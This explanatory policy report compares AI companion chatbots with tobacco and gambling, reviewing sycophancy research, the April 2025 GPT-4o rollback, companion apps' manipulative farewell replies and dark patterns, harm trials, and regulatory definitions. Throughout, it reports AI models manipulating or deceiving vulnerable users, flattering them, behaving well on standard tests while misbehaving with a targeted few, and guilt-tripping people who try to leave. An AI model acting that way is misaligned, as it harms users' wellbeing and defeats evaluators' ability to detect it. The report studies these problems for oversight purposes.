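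Average scores can hide misbehavior that is concentrated among a few users. Suppose a model misbehaves in 90% of conversations with vulnerable users and 1% of conversations with everyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8%, which looks like a minor fault. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model from the 2% experiment, it scored about the same as before training.

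Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate replies. The study therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The models were also small, although the team found similar behaviour in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training on approval doesn't always have much effect on engagement. At Chai, 84% of user ratings were the maximum four stars, and reward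 models trained on ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Commercial developers usually combine approval with other rewards, such as accuracy and safety, and hope that these limit flattery. This failed publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was too flattering. When a user jokingly asked whether to open a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

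OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly detailed explanation. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy back. As in the goodnight example, adding a new term to a score reduces the influence of the old terms, even if nobody changes them.

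OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and the tests it did run didn't catch the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and in a live experiment the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

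Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in the live experiment preferred the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep the conversation going, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

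OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its measures in live experiments, but its account of the decision doesn't mention how often users returned each day or whether they came back daily. If the employees are right, both retention and user approval contributed to the decision to release HH. The employees spoke anonymously, so the best way to check their claim would be to read the launch documents.

The rollback was also only partial, because OpenAI wanted to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was one of the versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

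The episode is strong evidence of the training's effect, because OpenAI examined its own training and blamed the weight it had given to users' approval. It is much weaker evidence of intent than the tobacco files. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. Staff had raised the problem before the launch, but the company withdrew the update within days, whereas cigarette makers defended "light" brands for decades.

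OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, but sycophancy has persisted elsewhere. According to Anthropic figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic presented these subjects as exceptions, but they are close to what people discuss with companions. An average that included uses such as coding and homework would therefore understate the problem for companion users. Anthropic used its own definition of sycophancy, and OpenAI published no comparable rate for GPT-4o, so the figures can't show whether the industry has improved.

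### Keeping whatever holds users

Live experiments can push a product towards retaining users even if its training never rewarded that. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online forum post, makes this argument about chatbots in general. Its author counted five announced updates in October 2025 that affected their own use of ChatGPT.

The argument holds only to the extent that retention affects which version a company keeps. A company that judged versions by whether users solved their problems would select for that instead. Live experiments also shape a model less precisely than training does, because an experiment compares a handful of versions, while training adjusts a model after each of many thousands of scored replies. But a company can select for retention this way without bad intent, and the selection leaves no trace in the reward model, so an investigator who looked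 only at training would miss it.

Goodbyes are a good place to look for the effects of training, because the user has made it clear that she wants to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged by hand whether they were emotionally manipulative, for instance by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going.

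The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, or 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none, so a companion app can evidently let users leave. Flourish's maker, a public benefit corporation (a company with a social purpose in its charter), sells it as a wellness aid.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Each got one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how much they would want to stop using the app.

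| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

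Every manipulative reply kept people longer than a plain farewell. The most effective reply hinted that the companion had something left to say, and it didn't make people significantly more likely to want to quit the app. The risk of losing customers may therefore discourage companies from making companions that beg or threaten, but it is unlikely to stop them from using such hints. In another experiment, the hint worked about equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

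Curiosity explained the extra time people spent after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages they sent after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, as they might with a human. This is more useful to a regulator than the number of seconds, because it is a case where engagement rose while people were trying to leave.

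The effects are small, with participants staying at most about 80 seconds longer than after a plain farewell. They were paid, had not used the chatbot before, and were required to say goodbye. In real logs from three chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, though the share was higher in long ones. No public evidence yet shows how these replies affect someone who gets them every night for a year.

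De Freitas and colleagues interpret the replies to users' goodbyes as evidence that some companies actively exploit the moment when a user tries to leave. That may be true, but the replies alone can't prove it. Thousands of novels in a model's training text would include many scenes of lovers begging each other to stay, so the model could produce similar replies without being trained to keep users talking. On several of the apps, users write the characters, and the researchers tested popular ones. Chai's published reward favoured replies that keep people writing, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps that used them. It may have changed its system since 2023, or that reward may mostly have produced livelier conversation. It would be a mistake to infer either an app's training or its replies from the other.

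### What companion apps build around the chatbot

Interface features are easier to trace to a company's decisions than a chatbot's words are, because a language model can produce a needy sentence without anyone planning it, but someone has to design a daily reward. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. One researcher followed a script on each app, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription, and recorded the screen. Two others independently annotated most of the recordings.

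They counted 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users to the company's benefit at their own expense, whether or not the designer intended it. The counts depend on judgement and on how many screens an app has, so they are a poor basis for ranking the apps. The individual features tell a regulator more:

- Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky puts the reward on the subscription page.
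- The same three apps assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy".
- Linky and Paradot pay users in currency to switch on notifications. Linky then sends dozens a day, many of them suggestive, and turning them off takes at least four settings on two screens.
- Linky contains slot-machine mini-games and card draws of the kind found in mobile games, where the player pays for a random prize.

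The comparison with gambling is literal for Linky, though the daily rewards and relationship levels resemble loyalty schemes more than slot machines, since the user knows in advance what she will get. They still give her a reason to open the app even when she has nothing to say.

When the researchers said they were about to unsubscribe and delete each app, Nomi's companion pleaded with them to stay, and Linky's and Replika's asked them to explain themselves. HiWaifu's mildly reproached them and then walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. These were single messages to a new user, so they show what the apps can do but not how often they do it.

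Some of the pressure on users to stay comes from fixed text. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the message that Character.AI displayed in 2025 to users who wanted to delete their accounts. It warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared", among other things. A company can review a standard message in an account menu before anyone sees it, unlike a chatbot's reply, and would find it hard to blame the model for what the message says.

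Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot also let users publish characters for others to chat with. Rauh and colleagues found that all three apps display each character's popularity and reward users for creating popular ones. This is another form of selection, because if clingy characters keep people chatting longer and so rise in the rankings, they will spread without the company training a model or running an experiment.

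### Which records to request

Outside tests can show what a companion does, but the reasons are in the company's files, which some regulators have started to request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into chatbots' effects on children, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). The subpoena covers sycophancy and the treatment of minors and older people. It also seeks documents on engagement, retention and the company's internal policies for its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI promised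 to respond "constructively", PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported.

In October 2026 eight states sued the company. They allege that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). To prove the claim about engineering, they would need records much like these:

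| Record | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definitions, with weights and dates | Whether the company rewarded continuation, return visits or approval, and when that changed | Side effects that nobody planned |
| Data and instructions behind the reward models | What counted as a good reply, and who decided | How strongly the reward shaped the final model |
| Experiment logs, including rejected versions | How each change affected use, approval and any measure of benefit | Anything the company chose not to measure |
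| Launch criteria and decision memos | Which results decided the matter, and who objected | Conversations that nobody wrote down |
| Retention dashboards, staff targets and bonuses | What managers watched and what the company paid them for | Whether a target changed the product |
| Character instructions and notification rules | Whether a person wrote the clingy behaviour | Behaviour the model picked up in training |

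Experiment logs and launch decisions are especially useful together, because a regulator can use them to infer how much weight a company gives retention relative to quality, even if nobody wrote it down. If a company launches a version that lowers its quality score by 0.02 and raises the share of users who return by 0.05, it has acted as if the weight on retention were at least 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If it then rejects a version that lowers quality by 0.03 for the same gain, the weight is at most 0.6. A few dozen decisions could narrow the range considerably. Computing cost and safety also affect launches, so a regulator would need the memos to check whether they explain a decision. The method also fails if the "quality" score consists of thumbs-up ratings, since flattery would then count as quality.

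The request should cover chat messages as well as formal reports, since employees discussed their doubts about HH on Slack. It should also require the company to keep copies of old models. Anyone can still test a cigarette from an old pack, but the public could use the April version of GPT-4o for only a few days. With a saved copy, a regulator could run its own compliance tests on the version that users had.

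Smaller companies may have few records to give a regulator. A start-up that rents its model from another firm may never have trained a reward model, and its most revealing record could be a page of instructions for how the character should behave. In that case the regulator would also need records from the firm that supplied the model.

### Checking a claim not to optimise for time spent

OpenAI has publicly denied that it tries to maximise time on ChatGPT. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

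The denial therefore covers time spent, but not how often people return. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal doesn't contradict the August statement. OpenAI could reach it with a better product or with one that is harder to stay away from. The Chai results show that return visits and conversation length respond to different rewards.

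A regulator could check the statement against OpenAI's reward definitions, experiment logs and staff targets. If the statement is true, the reward definitions should contain no term for time spent, or for close substitutes such as the number of messages or the chance that the user replies. The experiment logs should include versions of ChatGPT that helped people finish a task faster and so spend less time on it, and OpenAI should have launched most of those versions, even when daily return didn't rise. Staff targets should include some measure of whether people got what they wanted, and OpenAI should be able to explain how it measures that for someone who wanted companionship.

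The break reminders that OpenAI introduced on the day of the statement would make a good test case. During a long session, users see a message suggesting that it may be a good time for a break, with a button to keep chatting. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so they feel natural and helpful. If it compared several versions, the logs should show how many people stopped after each one, and whether the company kept the version that helped the most people stop or the one that reduced use the least.

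## Weighing the harm and testing the comparison

Proof that a company tuned its companion to increase use doesn't show that using it harms anyone. Researchers have looked for harm in randomised trials of a week to a month, and have followed some users for about a year. The average effects in the trials are small, and some are beneficial. Most signs of serious problems come from a minority of users, and nobody knows how large that minority is.

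Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If 100 people line up in order of loneliness, a change of 0.1 SD moves someone in the middle about four places, and a change of 0.5 SD moves them about nineteen.

### Relief from loneliness

Talking to a companion seems to make people less lonely for a while. In an experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people chatted with a friendly GPT-4 character for fifteen minutes a day for a week. Their average loneliness rating fell from 37 out of 100 before a session to 31 after it, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations. Their ratings after chatting were also lower than those of a group that only answered the daily questions. But 23% of the chatbot users dropped out, compared with 14% of the other group. Loneliness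 also fell gradually over the week in both groups, no faster among the chatbot users, so the relief doesn't seem to have built up from day to day.

A second experiment gave 1,381 people a single session with one of three chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion, by 2.1 with a businesslike assistant, and not at all with a bot that could do little besides arithmetic and grammar. Feeling heard explained far more of the companion's advantage than its competence did. Participants answered the same questions just before and just after the chat, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, but such guessing can't easily explain why the companion did so much better than the assistant.

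UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 new university students that tested whether the relief lasts. Every day for two weeks, the students texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a bot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person were less lonely at the end. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although it eased negative mood after a chat. Stanford researcher Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, and the trials so far fit that description. But new students have plenty of potential friends nearby, and Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly.

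In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in the participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.1 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, though only 442 people answered that survey. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

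This trial provides little direct evidence about companions. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help that they would normally have got from AI. If so, a chatbot can reduce contact with other people even when it isn't used as a companion. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have wanted to believe that doing so helped.

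### What warmth and flattery do

To test whether tuning itself causes harm, an experimenter has to change the chatbot's behaviour and hold everything else constant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with an open model in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with friend-like behaviour, such as claiming feelings or showing an interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they could precisely control how warm or cold the model was. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

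People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The gap in attachment widened over time. People with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 ± 0.05 SD) or social health.

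This is the best causal evidence that a design choice can increase emotional attachment without any matching benefit. The sadness was mild for most people, though, and much of its rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The behavioural evidence is also less clear. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, but people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones.

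Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery in a similar way in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

The study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group used no AI. The group whose AI agreed with them ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than the neutral group (5.5 versus 5.7 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 SD), but spent no less time with other people. They were also almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

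The researchers think people became less satisfied because the AI made them feel nearly as well understood as their friends did. This explanation is plausible, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say it was the most objective.

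Not every design change has a measurable effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They report slightly better outcomes with voice in the March 2025 version of the paper, but no significant effects from any of these conditions in the abstract on the Media Lab's website, which is the safer reading. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so we can't infer much from the trial about people who talk to a character for two hours every night.

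### Heavy use over longer periods

Fang and colleagues did find that people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier after four weeks, spent less time with others, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to heavy use. A divorce that month, for example, might well lead someone to talk to ChatGPT more and also to feel lonelier.

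The longest study of a dedicated companion app has the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about twelve months later. Those who used chatbots more intensely at follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This indirect link between chatbot use and well-being is very weak. A user 1 SD above average in intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with people, and each additional SD of time with people was associated with 0.14 SD higher well-being, so less time with people accounts for a difference in well-being of only about 0.02 SD (0.17 × 0.14).

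Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the results can't show which came first. Use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end. The heaviest users were also less likely to return for the second survey, which could hide harm among the people regulators most want to know about.

Another year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation. A broader measure of social connection showed only the reverse pattern, with people who felt less connected later using chatbots more. Both patterns could be real, and a lonely person could get caught in a loop, but the researchers urge caution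 because the analysis was exploratory.

### The minority who get into trouble

An average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a companion lowers the well-being of 3% of its users by 0.5 SD and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.015 SD, well inside the margin of error in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect that drop reliably. Academics can't run trials that large, though companies run live experiments on that scale.

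Kirk and colleagues looked for a minority by tracking each participant's trend over the month. For 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. Some people would show this pattern by chance or with any chatbot, so the comparison between groups is more informative. Warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, compared with cold versions. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, as they usually are with a companion, there was one extra case for every 11 people. The pattern is only a warning sign, since a person can be sad to finish a month of daily chats and still be able to stop.

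Reddit posts give a better idea of what serious trouble looks like. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 entries about addictive chatbot use and distinguished three types:

- escapist roleplay, in which the user gets lost in an invented story or world;
- pseudosocial companionship, in which the chatbot serves as a friend or partner;
- epistemic rabbit holes, in which the user can't stop asking questions.

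In all the types, according to Shen and colleagues, users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. People described relapses and conflict with the rest of their lives, which are standard signs of behavioural addiction. Different ways of quitting seemed to help with different types, and finding a substitute activity may work best for roleplay. Because the team searched for posts about addiction, the study can't show how common any of this is.

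In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities and sorted them by the role the AI played. They then looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. When the AI was a romantic partner, the signs that stood out were using it to change one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption of daily life was more often associated with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), even though those roles sound more wholesome.

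That is a useful warning against worrying only about AI girlfriends and boyfriends. But the researchers inferred the signs from what people wrote, without examining anyone, and people who post about their companions are unlikely to be typical users. Some signs are also weak evidence of a problem, such as using a companion to change one's mood, which many people do with music.

One small trial, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), points the other way. Its 183 participants either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Similarly, the students in the UBC trial were more likely to keep texting a stranger than to keep using the chatbot. An ordinary person who tries a companion for a few weeks apparently doesn't get hooked. A few people could still have trouble,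 since most people who try a slot machine don't get hooked either. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, treats dependency-like use as documented in some subgroups but not yet measured as a causal effect across the population.

### Testing the comparison premise by premise

The comparison with gambling and tobacco rests on five premises, and the evidence for companions is weaker than for cigarettes on all of them.

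| Premise | Cigarettes | Gambling machines | Companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers tuned the product to increase use | Very strong: court findings and company files | Strong on design, weaker on intent | Strong for one app in 2023, partial for others |
| Use becomes compulsive for some | Very strong | Strong | Credible personal accounts, but no reliable count |
| Heavy users supply much of the revenue | Strong | Strong | No public figures |
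| Harm grows with use | Very strong | Strong | Correlations, with mixed results |
| Users can't easily see the tuning | Strong | Strong | Moderate, from a few experiments |

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for friend-like behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. The scores don't show why the models became more friend-like. Companies may simply be giving people what they like in short tests.

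The evidence on compulsion differs greatly between the three products. In a 2015 US government survey, 68% of adult smokers wanted to stop and 55% had tried in the past year, but only 7% had recently succeeded. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that about 15% of people who played gambling machines every week were problem gamblers. No comparable figure exists for companions. A quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year had stopped using it. Many users can therefore leave, but the survey doesn't show how many of the rest had tried to stop.

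Gambling revenue is heavily concentrated among problem gamblers. The Productivity Commission put their share of spending on machines at about 40%, with estimates ranging from 22% to 60%. Even at the low estimate, a venue would lose more than a fifth of its machine income if all its problem gamblers stopped. Cigarette revenue also rises with use, since someone who smokes twenty a day buys twenty times as many as someone who smokes one.

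A companion app that charges a flat monthly fee can also depend on heavy users, even though they pay no more than other subscribers. Most apps have a free version, and heavy users are probably more likely to pay. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 50 of them heavy. If half of the heavy users and 2% of the others subscribe, the app has 25 + 19 = 44 subscribers, and heavy users supply 57% of its revenue. Paid extras and advertising would raise that share further. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are in the companies' billing records. Even with those records, a regulator would have to separate heavy users from compulsive ones, as the gambling estimates do.

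Harm from smoking rises steeply with use. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report estimated that the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely to develop lung cancer as a non-smoker, and a heavy smoker at least twenty times as likely. The Productivity Commission found that the risk of problems with gambling machines also rises steeply with how often people play. The evidence for chatbots is less clear. Fang and colleagues found that heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. Zhao and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day gained no more from giving it up, although people who had had an account for longer did.

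Strengthening a design feature doesn't always increase attachment, either. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the warmest put people off. A limit on extreme warmth could therefore fail to restrict the products that create the most attachment.

The same trial has the best evidence that users misread the tuning. Participants whose chatbot had no memory of their earlier conversations still rated the warm versions 13 points higher out of 100 for personalisation. They seem to have mistaken general friendliness for knowledge of themselves. Gamblers can be misled in a similar way when they hear a winning tune after a loss. However, many companion users in the Elon University survey did notice that the bot could be too agreeable.

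### Where companions differ

A chatbot contains no addictive substance, such as nicotine, that a regulator could measure or order a company to reduce. It could still be addictive, because addiction doesn't require a drug. People become addicted to gambling machines, and the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, which it defines by impaired control over gaming, growing priority over other activities, and continuation despite harm.

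A bigger practical problem is that companion users don't bet money. A gambler's losses appear on a bank statement, and a regulator can limit them. Companion users mainly lose time, and the same hour may be good for one person and bad for another. A man who spends an hour rehearsing an apology to his daughter is using the product well, unless he does it every evening instead of calling her. The company's logs would show sixty minutes of use in either case.

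Companions benefit some users, at least in the short term, so mistakes in regulating them can do more harm than mistakes in regulating tobacco. Even a badly designed rule will almost certainly improve health if it cuts smoking, but a rule that cuts companion use could take away someone's only source of comfort. Gambling is a closer comparison because many people enjoy it without harm, though few would say it helped them cope with a bereavement.

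Chatbots also give different users different replies. Two people who smoke the same brand inhale much the same chemicals, but experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot may give one user sensible advice and encourage another's harmful idea. An inspector who tests the product for an afternoon may therefore never see the harmful replies.

Finally, the product changes faster than researchers can study it. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its models or policies during their study, or how any changes affected their results. Studies of 1940s smokers still applied to cigarettes twenty years later, but a year-long study of a companion may describe a model that is no longer available. The changes can also cause distress, and *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) treats them as a risk that needs its own assessment. So a regulator who orders a company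 to fix a harmful companion may hurt some of the people most attached to it.

### The moral panic objection

Critics see much of this concern as the latest in a series of panics about new technology. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, makes the fullest recent version of this argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose argues that earlier generations had similar fears about television, video games and social media, and that "addiction" is not a medically accurate term for chatbot use. Cigarettes cause cancer, and no research shows that chatbots cause harm on a similar scale. Cigarettes are also harmful whatever the brand, while chatbots vary.

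Ambrose is right about the scale of the harm. The trials found nothing close to the twentyfold increase in lung cancer risk from smoking. Where they found effects, the averages were around 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. Shen and colleagues also cite critics who see too little evidence that heavy chatbot users suffer real impairment. Telling a legislature that companions are as harmful as cigarettes would go well beyond the evidence.

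The point about variation is a good argument against treating all chatbots alike, but it also suggests that harm depends on design, which is a reason to regulate the design. The same is true of gambling machines, which can differ in speed, stakes and how they present losses. Ambrose accepts part of this and objects to daily log-in rewards and to companions that become "sad" when a child stays away, but would leave the remedy to parental controls.

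The defence of sycophancy is weaker. Ambrose argues that users prefer affirming chatbots, and cites an Anthropic finding that only 9% of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic. But Anthropic found a much higher rate in conversations about relationships. Most people in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues also preferred the flattering AI, yet people who used it for three weeks became less satisfied with their friends. Users' choices in a short test are some evidence of what is good for them, but they aren't conclusive.

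Supporters of regulation reply that governments didn't wait for complete evidence on tobacco or gambling. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein similarly told the US Senate that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act" because decades of research on child development already show where the risks are (Prinstein, 2025). Brookings notes that the Surgeon General and the World Health Organization issued warnings about screens and children while scientists were still debating the evidence.

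History supports this reply only in part. The 1964 Surgeon General's report called smoking a habit, not an addiction, and Surgeon General C. Everett Koop declared nicotine addictive only in 1988. By then the United States had required warnings on cigarette packs for more than twenty years and had banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. So legislators acted before the science of addiction was settled, but they already had very strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas the size of the harm from AI companions is uncertain.

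Gambling is a better precedent than tobacco for acting early, but a less comfortable one. Congress restricted the shipment of gambling machines between states in 1951, almost thirty years before American psychiatrists recognised pathological gambling as a disorder. It did so out of concern about organised crime, and many earlier bans rested on moral disapproval. A critic could fairly call some of those laws products of moral panic, even though later research found that the machines seriously harm a minority of people.

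How much evidence a regulator needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Users would lose very little if a company had to stop its companion from pleading with them when they say goodbye, even if the pleading turned out to do only slight harm. A ban on companions for isolated adults would need much better evidence than anyone has now. Children are the hardest case, because most of the proposed laws concern them and none of these trials studied them. Prinstein's argument from child development is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the harm is or how many children companions help.

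## Deciding which products the rules cover and what the law allows

A law that covers only companion apps will miss most people who turn to AI for company. Extending it to every chatbot would also regulate products such as parcel-tracking bots. US states have defined the covered products in different ways, and the European Commission has proposed its own definition. Whichever definition a state chooses, free speech law and Congress can limit what the state may require.

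### Five ways to define a companion

Four hypothetical products show how much the definition matters. A romance app offers an AI boyfriend. A user talks to a general chatbot every night about his divorce. A shop's customer service bot has a first name and apologises warmly for late deliveries. In a fantasy game, an AI blacksmith remembers that the player once rescued his daughter.

Legislators can define a companion by its purpose. The CHAT Act, a US Senate bill, is one of the first federal efforts in this area, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act*. It covers software whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship or other emotional interaction. The romance app clearly qualifies. The general chatbot doesn't, because its maker sells it for everything from recipes to tax advice. The blacksmith is a hard case, and Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski argue in *Leveling Up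 Regulation* that the bill could accidentally cover video game characters.

A definition based on human-like features depends on how the product talks. It covers the general chatbot if the chatbot expresses sympathy and asks how the user slept, but it also covers the blacksmith and perhaps the shop's bot. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objected that a New York bill's language on simulated companionship could cover customer service bots and wellness apps.

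Defining AI companions by memory would cover any system that carries information from one session to the next. Memory helps a chatbot seem like someone who knows the user, but this definition would include a shop's bot that remembers last month's refund and exclude a romance app that deletes its chats every night. Memory is often a setting on general chatbots, so the law might protect users who leave it on but not those who switch it off.

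Legislators could also define the covered products by how people use them, which requires a threshold. Suppose 90% of the romance app's 1 million users (900,000 people) use it for companionship, as do 2% of the general chatbot's 500 million users (10 million people). A threshold of half of all users would cover only the app, and a threshold of a million people would cover only the chatbot. To cover both products, the law would have to apply when a product met either threshold. Companies would also have to classify private conversations to find out whether the law applied to them.

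The last option is to cover any system that its developer trained or selected for engagement, retention or approval. This would have covered GPT-4o after OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to its training. It would also cover a shop's bot trained on satisfaction scores, but it would miss a romance app that uses another company's ordinary model and instructs it to be clingy. Nobody outside the company could tell whether a product qualified without seeing the company's records.

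| Definition | Romance app | General chatbot used for comfort | Customer service bot | Game character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
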